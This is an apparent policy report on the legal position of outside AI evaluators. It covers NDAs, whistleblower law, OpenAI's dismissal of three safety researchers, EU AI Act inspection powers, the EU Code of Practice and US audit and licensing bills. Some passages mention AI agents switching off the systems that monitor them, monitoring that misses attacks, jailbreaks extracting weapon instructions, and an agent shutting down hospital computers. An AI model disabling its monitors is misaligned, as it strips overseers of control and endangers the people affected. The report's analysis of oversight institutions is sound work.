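A non-disclosure agreement can deter a report even if the law forbids retaliation, because a company that can't fire someone may still be able to sue them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but Sayidali and colleagues note that the law gave him little protection.

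Whistleblower laws generally override a confidentiality clause only for the reports they protect. For example, SB 53 forbids developers from making contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but this doesn't apply to contracts between developers and evaluators. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 applies to more people. It forbids anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, but it doesn't cover reports on other subjects or to other agencies.

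Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), an individual is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The rule isn't limited to the AI company's employees, so it can cover an evaluator's staff.

But the immunity has limits that matter a great deal in AI. It covers reports of suspected violations of law, so it doesn't clearly cover reports of a danger that is legal. The report has to be confidential, which excludes disclosures to journalists and posts on X. The immunity protects only against trade-secret claims, so the company might still sue for breach of contract. It also applies to individuals, so an evaluation organization can't count on it.

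Judges can refuse to enforce a contract that would harm the public interest, and one might well do so if a developer sued an evaluator for telling the FBI about an imminent attack. But the evaluator would learn the judge's decision only after being sued, so a nonprofit that can't afford a long lawsuit might decide to say nothing.

The EU directive provides broader protection. A person who makes a report does not violate any restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to think the report was necessary to reveal a breach, and nobody can waive this right by contract. The directive also protects going public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

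The American federal bill prevents contracts from waiving its rights and remedies, but it doesn't directly forbid confidentiality agreements that discourage reports. AIWI, a group that works on AI whistleblowing, proposes adding such a ban, modeled on the SEC's rule. AIWI also proposes protecting public disclosure if other channels have failed or are futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious.

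None of these laws permits an evaluator to search for proof in records she isn't authorized to access. The trade-secret immunity does not excuse unlawful access, and the EU directive does not excuse access that is itself a crime. If an evaluator finds an engineer's worrying note in a log she is allowed to read, she can include it in a protected report, but she would take a serious legal risk by opening training records she isn't authorized to see to check whether the engineer is right.

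The evaluator's contract could close some of these gaps. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators eventually take particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body if the developer's own procedures fail. If the contract names that body and permits the report, the evaluator doesn't have to prove that anybody broke the law. But the developer has to agree to this in advance, and has little reason to unless other developers do the same.

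### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and its later account appears in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The scope of that investigation had caused friction inside the company. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property. Korbak said he had worried internally that METR wouldn't get enough access.

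On September 1 the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's latest model, Astra. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, whom METR had contracted to help analyze the logs from the Hugging Face incident. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. About a week later OpenAI fired all three. Greenblatt denies having leaked confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

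Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", as quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property and told the Journal that OpenAI had authorized him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. Korbak wrote that the one reason OpenAI gave him, verbally and without details, was how he had communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

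Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had fired her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She also said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

OpenAI says the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its October 9 statement, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter, and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work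 with an outside evaluation group. It told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox wasn't itself the problem.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs, and an employer often has good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private. But OpenAI has not published what the three did, and they say it never gave them a written explanation. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is very critical of the company but concedes it may have legal and ethical reasons for its silence.

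Existing law might not have protected Korbak and Balesni even if their account is entirely correct. As safety researchers, they probably count as covered employees under SB 53. Their warnings to superiors might be protected if they reasonably believed that the danger was catastrophic, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. But SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people who may receive a protected report. So Korbak would have a weaker claim if OpenAI fired him purely for what he told METR than if it fired him for what he told his boss.

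The dismissals may have discouraged other staff from talking to evaluators. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to speak to third parties. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and sent him 11 sets of questions.

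OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators set some rules, but the rules are restrictive. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo Research's team may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said the evaluators can ask to talk to more employees. Mowshowitz explains that Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

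These rules would have spared Korbak some guesswork. They also mean that an unapproved engineer can't confide in Apollo Research without the company finding out. The people who most need to speak privately are often the ones a company wouldn't think to approve.

### One danger and four people who might report it

Suppose a developer uses AI agents to write its software, and tests have shown twice that an agent can switch off the system that monitors it. The executives know this but decide to release their next model first and fix the problem later. No law clearly requires them to do otherwise. A similar conflict has been reported at OpenAI. Two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. The executives reportedly answered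 that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule.

The table shows whether each of four people or organizations could safely report the danger to an appropriate authority.

| Who reports | State law today | Federal bill, if passed | EU directive, where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's employee | Probably in New York and Illinois; in California, only if her job covers such risks and the danger is catastrophic or breaches SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the developer is breaching the AI Act |
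| An embedded evaluator's employee | Probably not | Yes against her own employer; probably not against the developer | Yes, on the same condition |
| The evaluator organization | No | Probably not | Only through a person who made a protected report |
| An uninvited academic | Probably not | Yes against her university; not against the developer | Doubtful against the developer |

The developer's employee has the best protection, but she still has to show that the danger is specific. Federal courts interpreting the same phrase in the law for government employees consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Two recorded failures of a monitoring system are much better evidence than a general fear that AI agents may escape.

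The embedded evaluator's employee may know just as much, and may have run the tests herself. The federal bill would protect her from being fired by her own employer for going to a regulator. But her employer is probably on her side. The developer is more likely to retaliate, by withdrawing her login or asking her employer to replace her, and the bill probably doesn't cover that. She has also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the trade-secret immunity may not help her because she doesn't suspect a violation of law.

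Whistleblower law gives the uninvited academic little protection, but she also needs less. She has signed no non-disclosure agreement with the developer, so she can publish whatever she finds, though she risks losing her account. Her main problem is that she can't see the company's internal systems, so she would never have learned about the monitoring failures.

### Refusing to renew access

The evaluation organization has the most to lose, because the developer may never give it access again. A dismissed employee can sue for her old job and lost pay, but an organization that loses its access may have no lost income to sue for.

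American whistleblower law mostly doesn't cover this kind of harm. SB 53 protects employees, and Sarbanes-Oxley protects people in the terms and conditions of their employment. The federal bill also forbids retaliation in the terms of a contractor's work, so a freelancer might have a claim if a developer stopped hiring her after she went to Congress. But the bill protects a "covered individual", and the Supreme Court held in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) that "individual" in another statute meant a human being, which is also the word's ordinary meaning, so an organization such as METR would probably not qualify.

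Under the EU directive, refusing to renew access plausibly counts as retaliation, although the directive's examples mention non-renewal only for temporary employment contracts. For service contracts, they mention early termination and cancellation. But the examples aren't exhaustive, they include loss of business, and the directive defines retaliation to include omissions as well as acts. If a developer had renewed an evaluator's contract every year and stopped right after one of the evaluator's staff reported the developer to the Commission, a European court could well find retaliation. The developer would have to prove that it had another reason.

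A developer could usually find a pretext for denying access to an evaluator that had raised concerns. It can say that it wanted a different specialist, that its security rules had changed, or that its engineers had no time to host visitors. An employer can invent reasons for a dismissal too, but it normally has to explain why it ended a job that would otherwise have continued, whereas an evaluator's access usually ends by itself. Apollo Research's team of six is due to work at OpenAI for four months. If its two reports are harsh, OpenAI can let the four months run out and choose another evaluator for the next assessment, and Apollo Research would probably have no claim under any American whistleblower law.

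## Legal rights of access and required audits

A developer can let a critical evaluator's access run out because the evaluator usually has no legal right to it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to pass laws that could change this. The laws all concern outside scrutiny of AI, but they do four different things, and a legislature can choose any one of them without the others:

- A right to inspect lets a public authority demand access. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission this right over developers of general-purpose models, even if they have never hired an auditor.
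- A duty to hire an auditor makes the developer bring somebody in, but leaves the choice to the developer. Illinois imposes this duty from 2028 without naming a body to license the auditors.
- A licensing system establishes who counts as a qualified evaluator. California has created one, but no developer has to use the evaluators it approves.
- A right of entry lets evaluators demand access themselves. None of the AI laws discussed here grants one, though EU law gives researchers something similar for data held by large online platforms.

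If an authority had the right to inspect developers, an organization such as METR would benefit only if the authority appointed it. A law requiring developers to hire an auditor would help METR only if a developer chose it. A license would let METR compete for audit work, but developers might never order any.

### The European Commission's right to inspect

Rights to inspect are common in other industries. Charnock and colleagues cite American laws that provide for on-site inspection of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. The AI Act gives the Commission comparable powers over documents and models.

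According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, this article of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request the documentation that the act requires developers to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. The act's scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to make such a request if it needs the information for its own work. Each request must state a purpose and a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for anything they leave out.

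Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI department, evaluate a model on two grounds, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. The office can check whether the developer complies with the act if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, without first trying to get what it needs from documents. The scientific panel can prompt an investigation by sending a formal warning, which at least a simple majority of the panel must support under rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

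*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies how deep the access goes, which the act barely addresses. The European Commission can ask for source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. Its access can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". On paper, this is more than METR negotiated at Anthropic, since METR's access excludes the model's architecture.

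The regulation also lets the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging of the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. This can prevent the developer from using its logs to work out what an evaluator suspects. An evaluator who had to negotiate for this term would probably not get it.

But neither article gives the Commission a right to interview staff. If the evaluator who found the engineer's worrying note were working for the Commission, the Commission could use Article 91 to demand the training records, and the developer couldn't refuse simply because they were outside the scope of a contract. The Commission could also demand written answers from the developer. But the evaluator might never talk to the engineer, whereas Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR.

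### Experts who work for the Commission

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It can select them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as any contracts the expert has had with the developer or any other AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both worked with developers in 2026, so the Commission would have to consider that work if it assessed them. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify experts who have had such contracts, which is sensible because doing so might exclude the people with the most relevant experience.

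After the Commission appoints an expert, the developer can submit a reasoned objection but can't veto the appointment. The regulation lists three grounds for ending an appointment early: serious doubt about the expert's independence, a failure to protect confidential information, and an objection from the developer that clearly proves the expert unqualified. Because an unwelcome finding isn't among these grounds, the expert has a more secure position than METR or Apollo Research has at any developer, though the expert still has to please the Commission to be appointed again.

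The expert has this security, but she must protect the confidential information she sees, under both the AI Act and the professional secrecy rule in the EU's founding treaty. Nothing in the regulation lets her publish a report of her own. The developer can't stop the Commission from learning what she found, but the public may learn less than it does from METR's heavily redacted reports.

### What follows a refusal

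Before requesting access, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. If the Commission still wants access to the model, it adopts a decision specifying the technical means of access and a time limit. The developer must also make sure that no technical restriction materially impedes the evaluation, so an interface that is too slow to use would not comply.

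If the developer refuses, the Commission can open proceedings and send it preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission can then impose a fine. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the maximum as 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

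If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, based on preliminary evidence of an infringement. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, which a developer about to launch a new model might fear more than a fine.

These powers are very new. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates the start of the Commission's enforcement to August 2, 2026, and the regulation on access took effect eight days later. The AI Office also needs technical staff who can use deep access. In 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of the EU's safety code for advanced models warned that the office had too few technical staff, and supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. A small unit would be able to inspect only a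 few of the leading models, even with the right to inspect them all.

### Outside evaluation before release under the EU code

The obligation to invite any other evaluators comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, not from the Commission's powers. The code is voluntary, and developers can sign and follow it to show that they comply with the act. Its rules on outside evaluators are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies only to the most advanced models. The drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

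Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model before its release, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators should get adequate access to the model, which can include its activations, its chain of thought and a helpful-only version. They should also get enough computing power and relevant information about the training data and earlier test results. Signatories may not store or analyze the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission.

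A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment. It can also go without them if it searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer could abuse this second exemption by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept.

However, the developer's report on the model to the AI Office must describe the access it gave to outside evaluators and why it chose them, or justify having none. A developer that had none must also allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office can therefore see from these reports if a developer has tested several models in a row without outside evaluators.

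The developer's report must also include any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. These obligations are often in a contract that the developer wrote, so a non-disclosure agreement could limit what the AI Office receives automatically. The Commission could still demand the missing information from the developer under Article 91, but only if it realized that something was missing.

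### Access and retaliation after release

The code's measure on monitoring after release covers both evaluators' access and their legal protection. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. As with the pre-release rules, models that are similarly safe to an earlier one are exempt.

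A safe harbor wouldn't give a researcher access to the helpful-only version of a model. Under the code, she can apply for that access, but she has no right to be accepted. The developer writes its own selection criteria, which it must publish, and it can admit fewer people to the helpful-only version than to the ordinary one.

If the developer accepts her, it "will not take any legal or technical retaliation" against her for testing the model or publishing what she finds. In practice, this means no lawsuits and no account bans, which are the same two threats that Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to give up. The promise holds as long as she meets five conditions:

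- She doesn't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the developer has expressly permitted it.
- She doesn't intentionally access or use sensitive user data in violation of EU law. If she does come across such data, she collects only what is necessary, doesn't spread it, and deletes it as soon as she legally can.
- She doesn't intentionally use her access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security.
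- She doesn't use her findings to threaten anybody. Announcing that she will publish on an agreed date doesn't count as a threat.
- She follows the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

The procedure in the last condition can't let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

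That exception is reasonable when a jailbreak extracts instructions for a biological weapon and the developer can't yet block it. But a developer could claim the exception for many serious flaws, and the code doesn't appoint anyone to decide whether the delay is justified. If a researcher publishes on day 31 against the developer's wishes, the developer may treat her as having broken the procedure.

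The protection has two other gaps. The code includes it only in the measure on released models, so an evaluator who tests an unreleased model has to get the same promise in a contract. It also covers only legal and technical retaliation. If a developer's only response to an embarrassing paper is to reject the researcher's next application, that is arguably neither legal nor technical retaliation. To challenge the rejection, she would have to show that the developer had misapplied its own criteria.

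### Who signed the code, and what that binds them to

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators. Meta is not listed, and Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that the company had announced it would not sign.

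Meta must still comply with the AI Act, and the Commission can inspect its models just as it can inspect OpenAI's. But Meta can demonstrate compliance in another way, and it has not promised outside evaluators free access or protection from retaliation.

The code creates no legally binding obligations, even for signatories, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. A researcher whose account OpenAI closed in breach of the clause therefore probably couldn't sue OpenAI under the code, but she could complain to the AI Office. For signatories, the Commission focuses enforcement on whether they adhere to the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), so her complaint would at least concern something the office monitors.

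Signatories' main incentive to keep the promise is that the code gives them a ready-made way to show compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that a company that opts out of a chapter loses this advantage for the duties the chapter covers. A company that ignored the clause could expect harder questions and perhaps a formal investigation. The Commission probably wouldn't fine a developer solely for banning one researcher, though, because the rule against retaliation comes from the code and the fines are for breaches of the act.

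### Illinois's annual audit

American law has moved toward audits and licenses. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) list five state laws on independent evaluation enacted by October 2026. Only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo an audit.

That law, SB 315, dates from July 2026 and applies to large developers of the most advanced models. From 2028 they must hire a third party every year to perform what the statute calls an "independent audit of compliance", according to Charnock and colleagues. The same section requires these developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test the measures meant to reduce them.

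Whereas METR looks for dangers, a compliance auditor checks whether the company has done what the law requires, and can do part of this from documents. A developer may be able to comply fully with a vague framework and still have poor safeguards. A good auditor would notice this, but might have to report it as a comment rather than a violation.

Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers. This can't sensibly prohibit the audit fee, because the developer hires the auditor, but it could exclude firms with larger financial ties. Accenture, for example, would be a questionable auditor for Anthropic because of their partnership on evaluation, but it might be acceptable for a developer with which it had no such partnership.

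Financial independence also doesn't guarantee distance from developers. Kalkar and colleagues point out that there are few qualified evaluators and that many share friends, professional networks and assumptions with developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations that carry out or promote independent evaluation, so they have an interest in expanding the field. But METR's account of holding back to protect its relationships supports their concern.

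An annual audit can also go out of date quickly. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version of a model shouldn't automatically carry over to the next. If a developer passes an audit in January and replaces its main model in March, then for ten months its latest audit could describe a model it no longer sells.

### State licenses for evaluators

California took a different approach in September 2026 by regulating evaluators. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency can designate an organization as an independent verification organization, a body that assesses AI systems against set criteria. The organization must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Organizations that want to serve in this role are expected to be designated by 2028, but developers don't have to order evaluations from them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors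 to register with the state by 2029.

So California could designate excellent evaluators and find no developer willing to give them access. The designation may still be useful if others rely on it. For instance, an insurer could refuse to cover a developer without an assessment from a designated organization, or another state could accept California's designation as proof of competence.

A license also gives the government some power over the evaluator. Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would create a voluntary license that the state could revoke if an organization lost its independence or used obsolete methods. This is a sensible safeguard against bad evaluators, but a license holder that criticized a company with influence in the state government might worry that officials would unfairly judge its methods obsolete.

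Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, set up a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five verification organizations to assess AI systems against state standards. Participation is voluntary, but a company whose system passes can get what the law calls "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so the assessment could help the company in court if someone sues over harm the system caused. This benefit could attract companies that would otherwise not take part, but it also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient organization, if the state lets them choose. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether verification organizations would be useful.

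Unlike the Illinois audit, which covers the developers of the underlying models, Connecticut's pilot covers AI systems in use, such as software that screens job applicants. This focus helps ordinary people affected by AI, but it creates another access problem. An employer that buys a screening tool rarely knows how the developer trained the model inside it, so an evaluator who sees all the employer's records may still be unable to answer the most important questions.

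Kalkar and colleagues recount a similar case in Michigan, where the state's auditor general requested data about an algorithmic system at the unemployment insurance agency. The agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to retrieve the data, and failed to supply credible, complete and timely records, which impeded the audits. An audit right therefore has to cover the organization that holds the information, even if that organization is not the one under audit.

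### The federal bills and immunity for verifiers

Two federal proposals would combine mandatory assessments with a licensing system. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an assessment every six months, twice as often as the Illinois audit. Verification organizations licensed through the Department of Commerce would check whether the developers were mitigating catastrophic risks, so a developer couldn't hire just any firm that claimed to be competent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop evaluation frameworks and standards.

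The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a discussion draft from June 2026, circulated for comment before formal introduction. It also provides for assessments every six months, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the verification organizations. In October 2026, Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as a draft and the FRONTIER AI Act as a bill, so neither gave evaluators any legal right of access.

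The draft would make verification organizations immune from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. This immunity would let small organizations accept deep access that they would otherwise decline because a lawsuit could ruin them.

But immunity this broad would also protect careless evaluators from lawsuits by the public. If a verification organization approved a developer's safeguards after barely testing them, and an AI agent then shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might have no claim against the organization. Lawsuits are one of the few ways to punish a careless auditor, especially if the developer is happy with the careless audit. The government could revoke the organization's license, but that wouldn't compensate anyone.

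The exception for willful misconduct also limits how much the immunity would protect honest evaluators. An evaluator who leaks a document by accident would probably be protected, because she was careless at worst. One who deliberately publishes a redacted passage because she thinks the redaction hides a serious danger has acted willfully. The developer would call it misconduct, and she would have to wait for a court to decide whether it was. Immunity from lawsuits also would not oblige a developer to hire the same evaluator again.

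The draft would also override some state laws on AI. If it displaced the Illinois audit, developers would instead face a more frequent assessment by licensed evaluators, which could well be an improvement. The danger is that Congress might keep the override but weaken the assessments meant to replace state law.

Even a strong right of access doesn't determine what the government can do with the results. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator could prove that a company's monitoring missed 40 of 100 attacks without coming near that threshold. The EU's interim measures have a lower threshold, requiring an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of an infringement.

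### The rules side by side

| Law or code | Who must open what | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | What protects the evaluator | What follows refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Developers of general-purpose models: documents, information and the model, up to employee-level access | The Commission chooses, and can hire through public procurement | The developer has no veto; the Commission can have logging switched off | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
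| EU code, before release | Signatories with the most advanced models: the model and relevant information | The developer chooses and provides resources | Control over publishing findings; limits on the developer's use of test data | Closer scrutiny by the Commission; no direct penalty under the code |
| EU code, after release | The same signatories: best released version, chain of thought, version with the fewest safeguards | The developer chooses by published criteria; access is free | No lawsuits or account bans, on five conditions | The same as before release |
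| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers: an annual audit of compliance from 2028 | The developer hires the auditor | The auditor must be financially independent | A breach of state law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Whoever orders an evaluation | An official credential, but no right of access | Nothing |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Companies that volunteer: their AI systems | The state approves up to five organizations | State approval | The company forgoes help in civil cases |
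| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Large developers: an assessment every six months | The Department of Commerce licenses evaluators | A federal license | Nothing unless Congress passes it |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developers of the most advanced models: an assessment every six months | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation licenses evaluators | Immunity except for willful misconduct | Nothing unless Congress passes it |

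### What remains for the contract

Even when the law requires an audit, the audit normally begins with a contract between the developer and the auditor, which governs everything the law leaves open. If a law required only that every developer hire an independent auditor once a year, a developer could comply by giving its auditor three days and a folder of policies. Another would also comply if it opened all its systems but classified everything the auditor saw as confidential and had the report sent to its own lawyers. So would a third that interviewed four firms and hired the one with the mildest past reports.

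A law can close some of these gaps without closing all of them. The Commission's regulation closes the gaps in scope and choice of expert, because the Commission decides what access it needs and who the expert is. The EU code limits secrecy after release by capping most publication delays at 30 business days, but it lets the developer choose the evaluator. Illinois also lets the developer choose its auditor, but requires the auditor to be financially independent.

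Even a legal audit requirement with few details strengthens the auditor's position in negotiations. A developer that volunteers for an evaluation can turn away every evaluator, but one that must be audited has to replace any auditor it rejects before the deadline, so an exit clause is much less useful to it. The auditor gains more when she has fewer competitors. If only three firms qualify, she can insist on seeing training records and interviewing staff, but if 50 qualify, another firm will probably accept worse terms. Strict licensing can therefore strengthen auditors against developers by keeping out firms that would undercut them, though if it is too strict, there may be nobody left to do the audits.

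A public authority can also obtain evidence that an evaluator's contract keeps out of a published report, because the authority isn't a party to that contract. The redactions that bind METR in its study of research acceleration don't bind the Commission. If the Commission needed the missing evidence to assess whether Anthropic complied with the AI Act, it could demand it from Anthropic. It would have to protect the company's secrets, so other researchers still couldn't check METR's reasoning, but at least one reader outside the company would have seen both the conclusions and the evidence.

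A private auditor can't compel a developer to hand over records that it says are outside the scope of the audit, but she can say in her report that she couldn't reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence to count as a valid result, so that a developer can't pass by withholding records. This works only if the law attaches a consequence to that finding. If a law requires an audit but doesn't say what follows an inconclusive one, the developer can withhold the records, receive an inconclusive report and truthfully announce that it has completed its annual audit.

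## Does protecting evaluators reduce their access?

A developer can usually refuse to give an evaluator access, except in the Commission's inspections and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. If developers couldn't sue evaluators, edit their reports or punish them for raising concerns, some might decide not to give them access at all. Laws meant to help evaluators could then protect their freedom to publish but leave them without access to the systems they want to evaluate.

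Charnock and colleagues write that, as long as assessments are voluntary, well-intentioned developers that host evaluators take on legal and reputational risk that other developers avoid. This could have a "chilling effect" on how many developers take part and how much they show. But Charnock and colleagues also think that developers will largely have to accept the risk, because the purpose of an assessment is to find out whether something is wrong.

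The argument that protection reduces access has four premises:

1. Protection makes damaging findings more likely to come out.
2. Developers expect this and count it as a cost.
3. Developers are free to refuse access, narrow it or choose another evaluator.
4. The credibility that developers gain from a protected evaluator doesn't make up for the cost.

The argument needs all four, and how plausible they are depends on whether the law protects testing, confidential reports to an authority, or publication.

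### Protected testing

A safe harbor for testing released models probably exposes more flaws, because researchers no longer have to choose milder attacks to protect their accounts. Developers may see this as a drawback, but criminals and journalists can find flaws in a public chatbot too, so the developer might have faced the same embarrassment later without the safe harbor. OpenAI voluntarily extended its own safe harbor in 2024, which suggests it didn't expect the change to do it much harm.

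A safe harbor is unlikely to make researchers lose access to a chatbot that is already on sale, because the developer would have to stop selling it to keep every researcher away. The developer can still withdraw features such as log-probabilities, so researchers might lose some of their tools.

Evaluators can get a helpful-only version of a model only if the developer gives it to them, and promising not to retaliate against them makes that riskier for the developer. Even so, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU code, which asks developers both to provide this access and to promise not to retaliate. A developer worried about the risk can still limit access to very few people.

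### Confidential reports to an authority

If the law protects an evaluator who warns a regulator, the regulator is more likely to hear of a danger. The public may be less likely to hear of it, because an evaluator who can safely warn a regulator has less reason to call a journalist.

The extra exposure is also smaller than it looks. California already protects a developer's safety staff when they report a catastrophic danger, so a developer that wants to hide one from the state already has to worry that its own engineers will report it. Protecting evaluators adds the most exposure when they find something the staff had missed, as METR did in 2026 when it reported previously unknown vulnerabilities in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

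How much a developer fears a confidential report to a regulator probably depends on what it wants to hide. A developer that worries mainly about its methods loses little, because the regulator can keep trade secrets from competitors. A developer that has broken the law loses more, because a regulator, unlike a newspaper, can fine it or delay a release.

According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a recent contract lets the nonprofit Transluce give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and take concerns directly to the committee. OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information in the public version. OpenAI was evidently more willing to let a few people read everything in confidence than to let everyone read it. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, so the contract is weak evidence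 of how OpenAI would feel about a regulator reading the same findings.

Developers would gain little credibility by volunteering for this kind of protection. Only the authority sees confidential reports, so the public can learn that an evaluator was free to make one, but not whether the evaluator did.

### Public reporting

The argument that protection reduces access is most convincing when the protection covers publication. An evaluator will publish some things the developer would have cut if the developer can't stop it, as METR did when it wrote that Anthropic's public report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

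Developers clearly see evaluators' freedom to publish as a drawback. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. A narrow right to redact should satisfy them if that is their only concern, but they will want more control if they also fear unfavorable findings. It will often be hard to tell these motives apart because, as one of Reuters' sources pointed out, the secrets companies consider crucial can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

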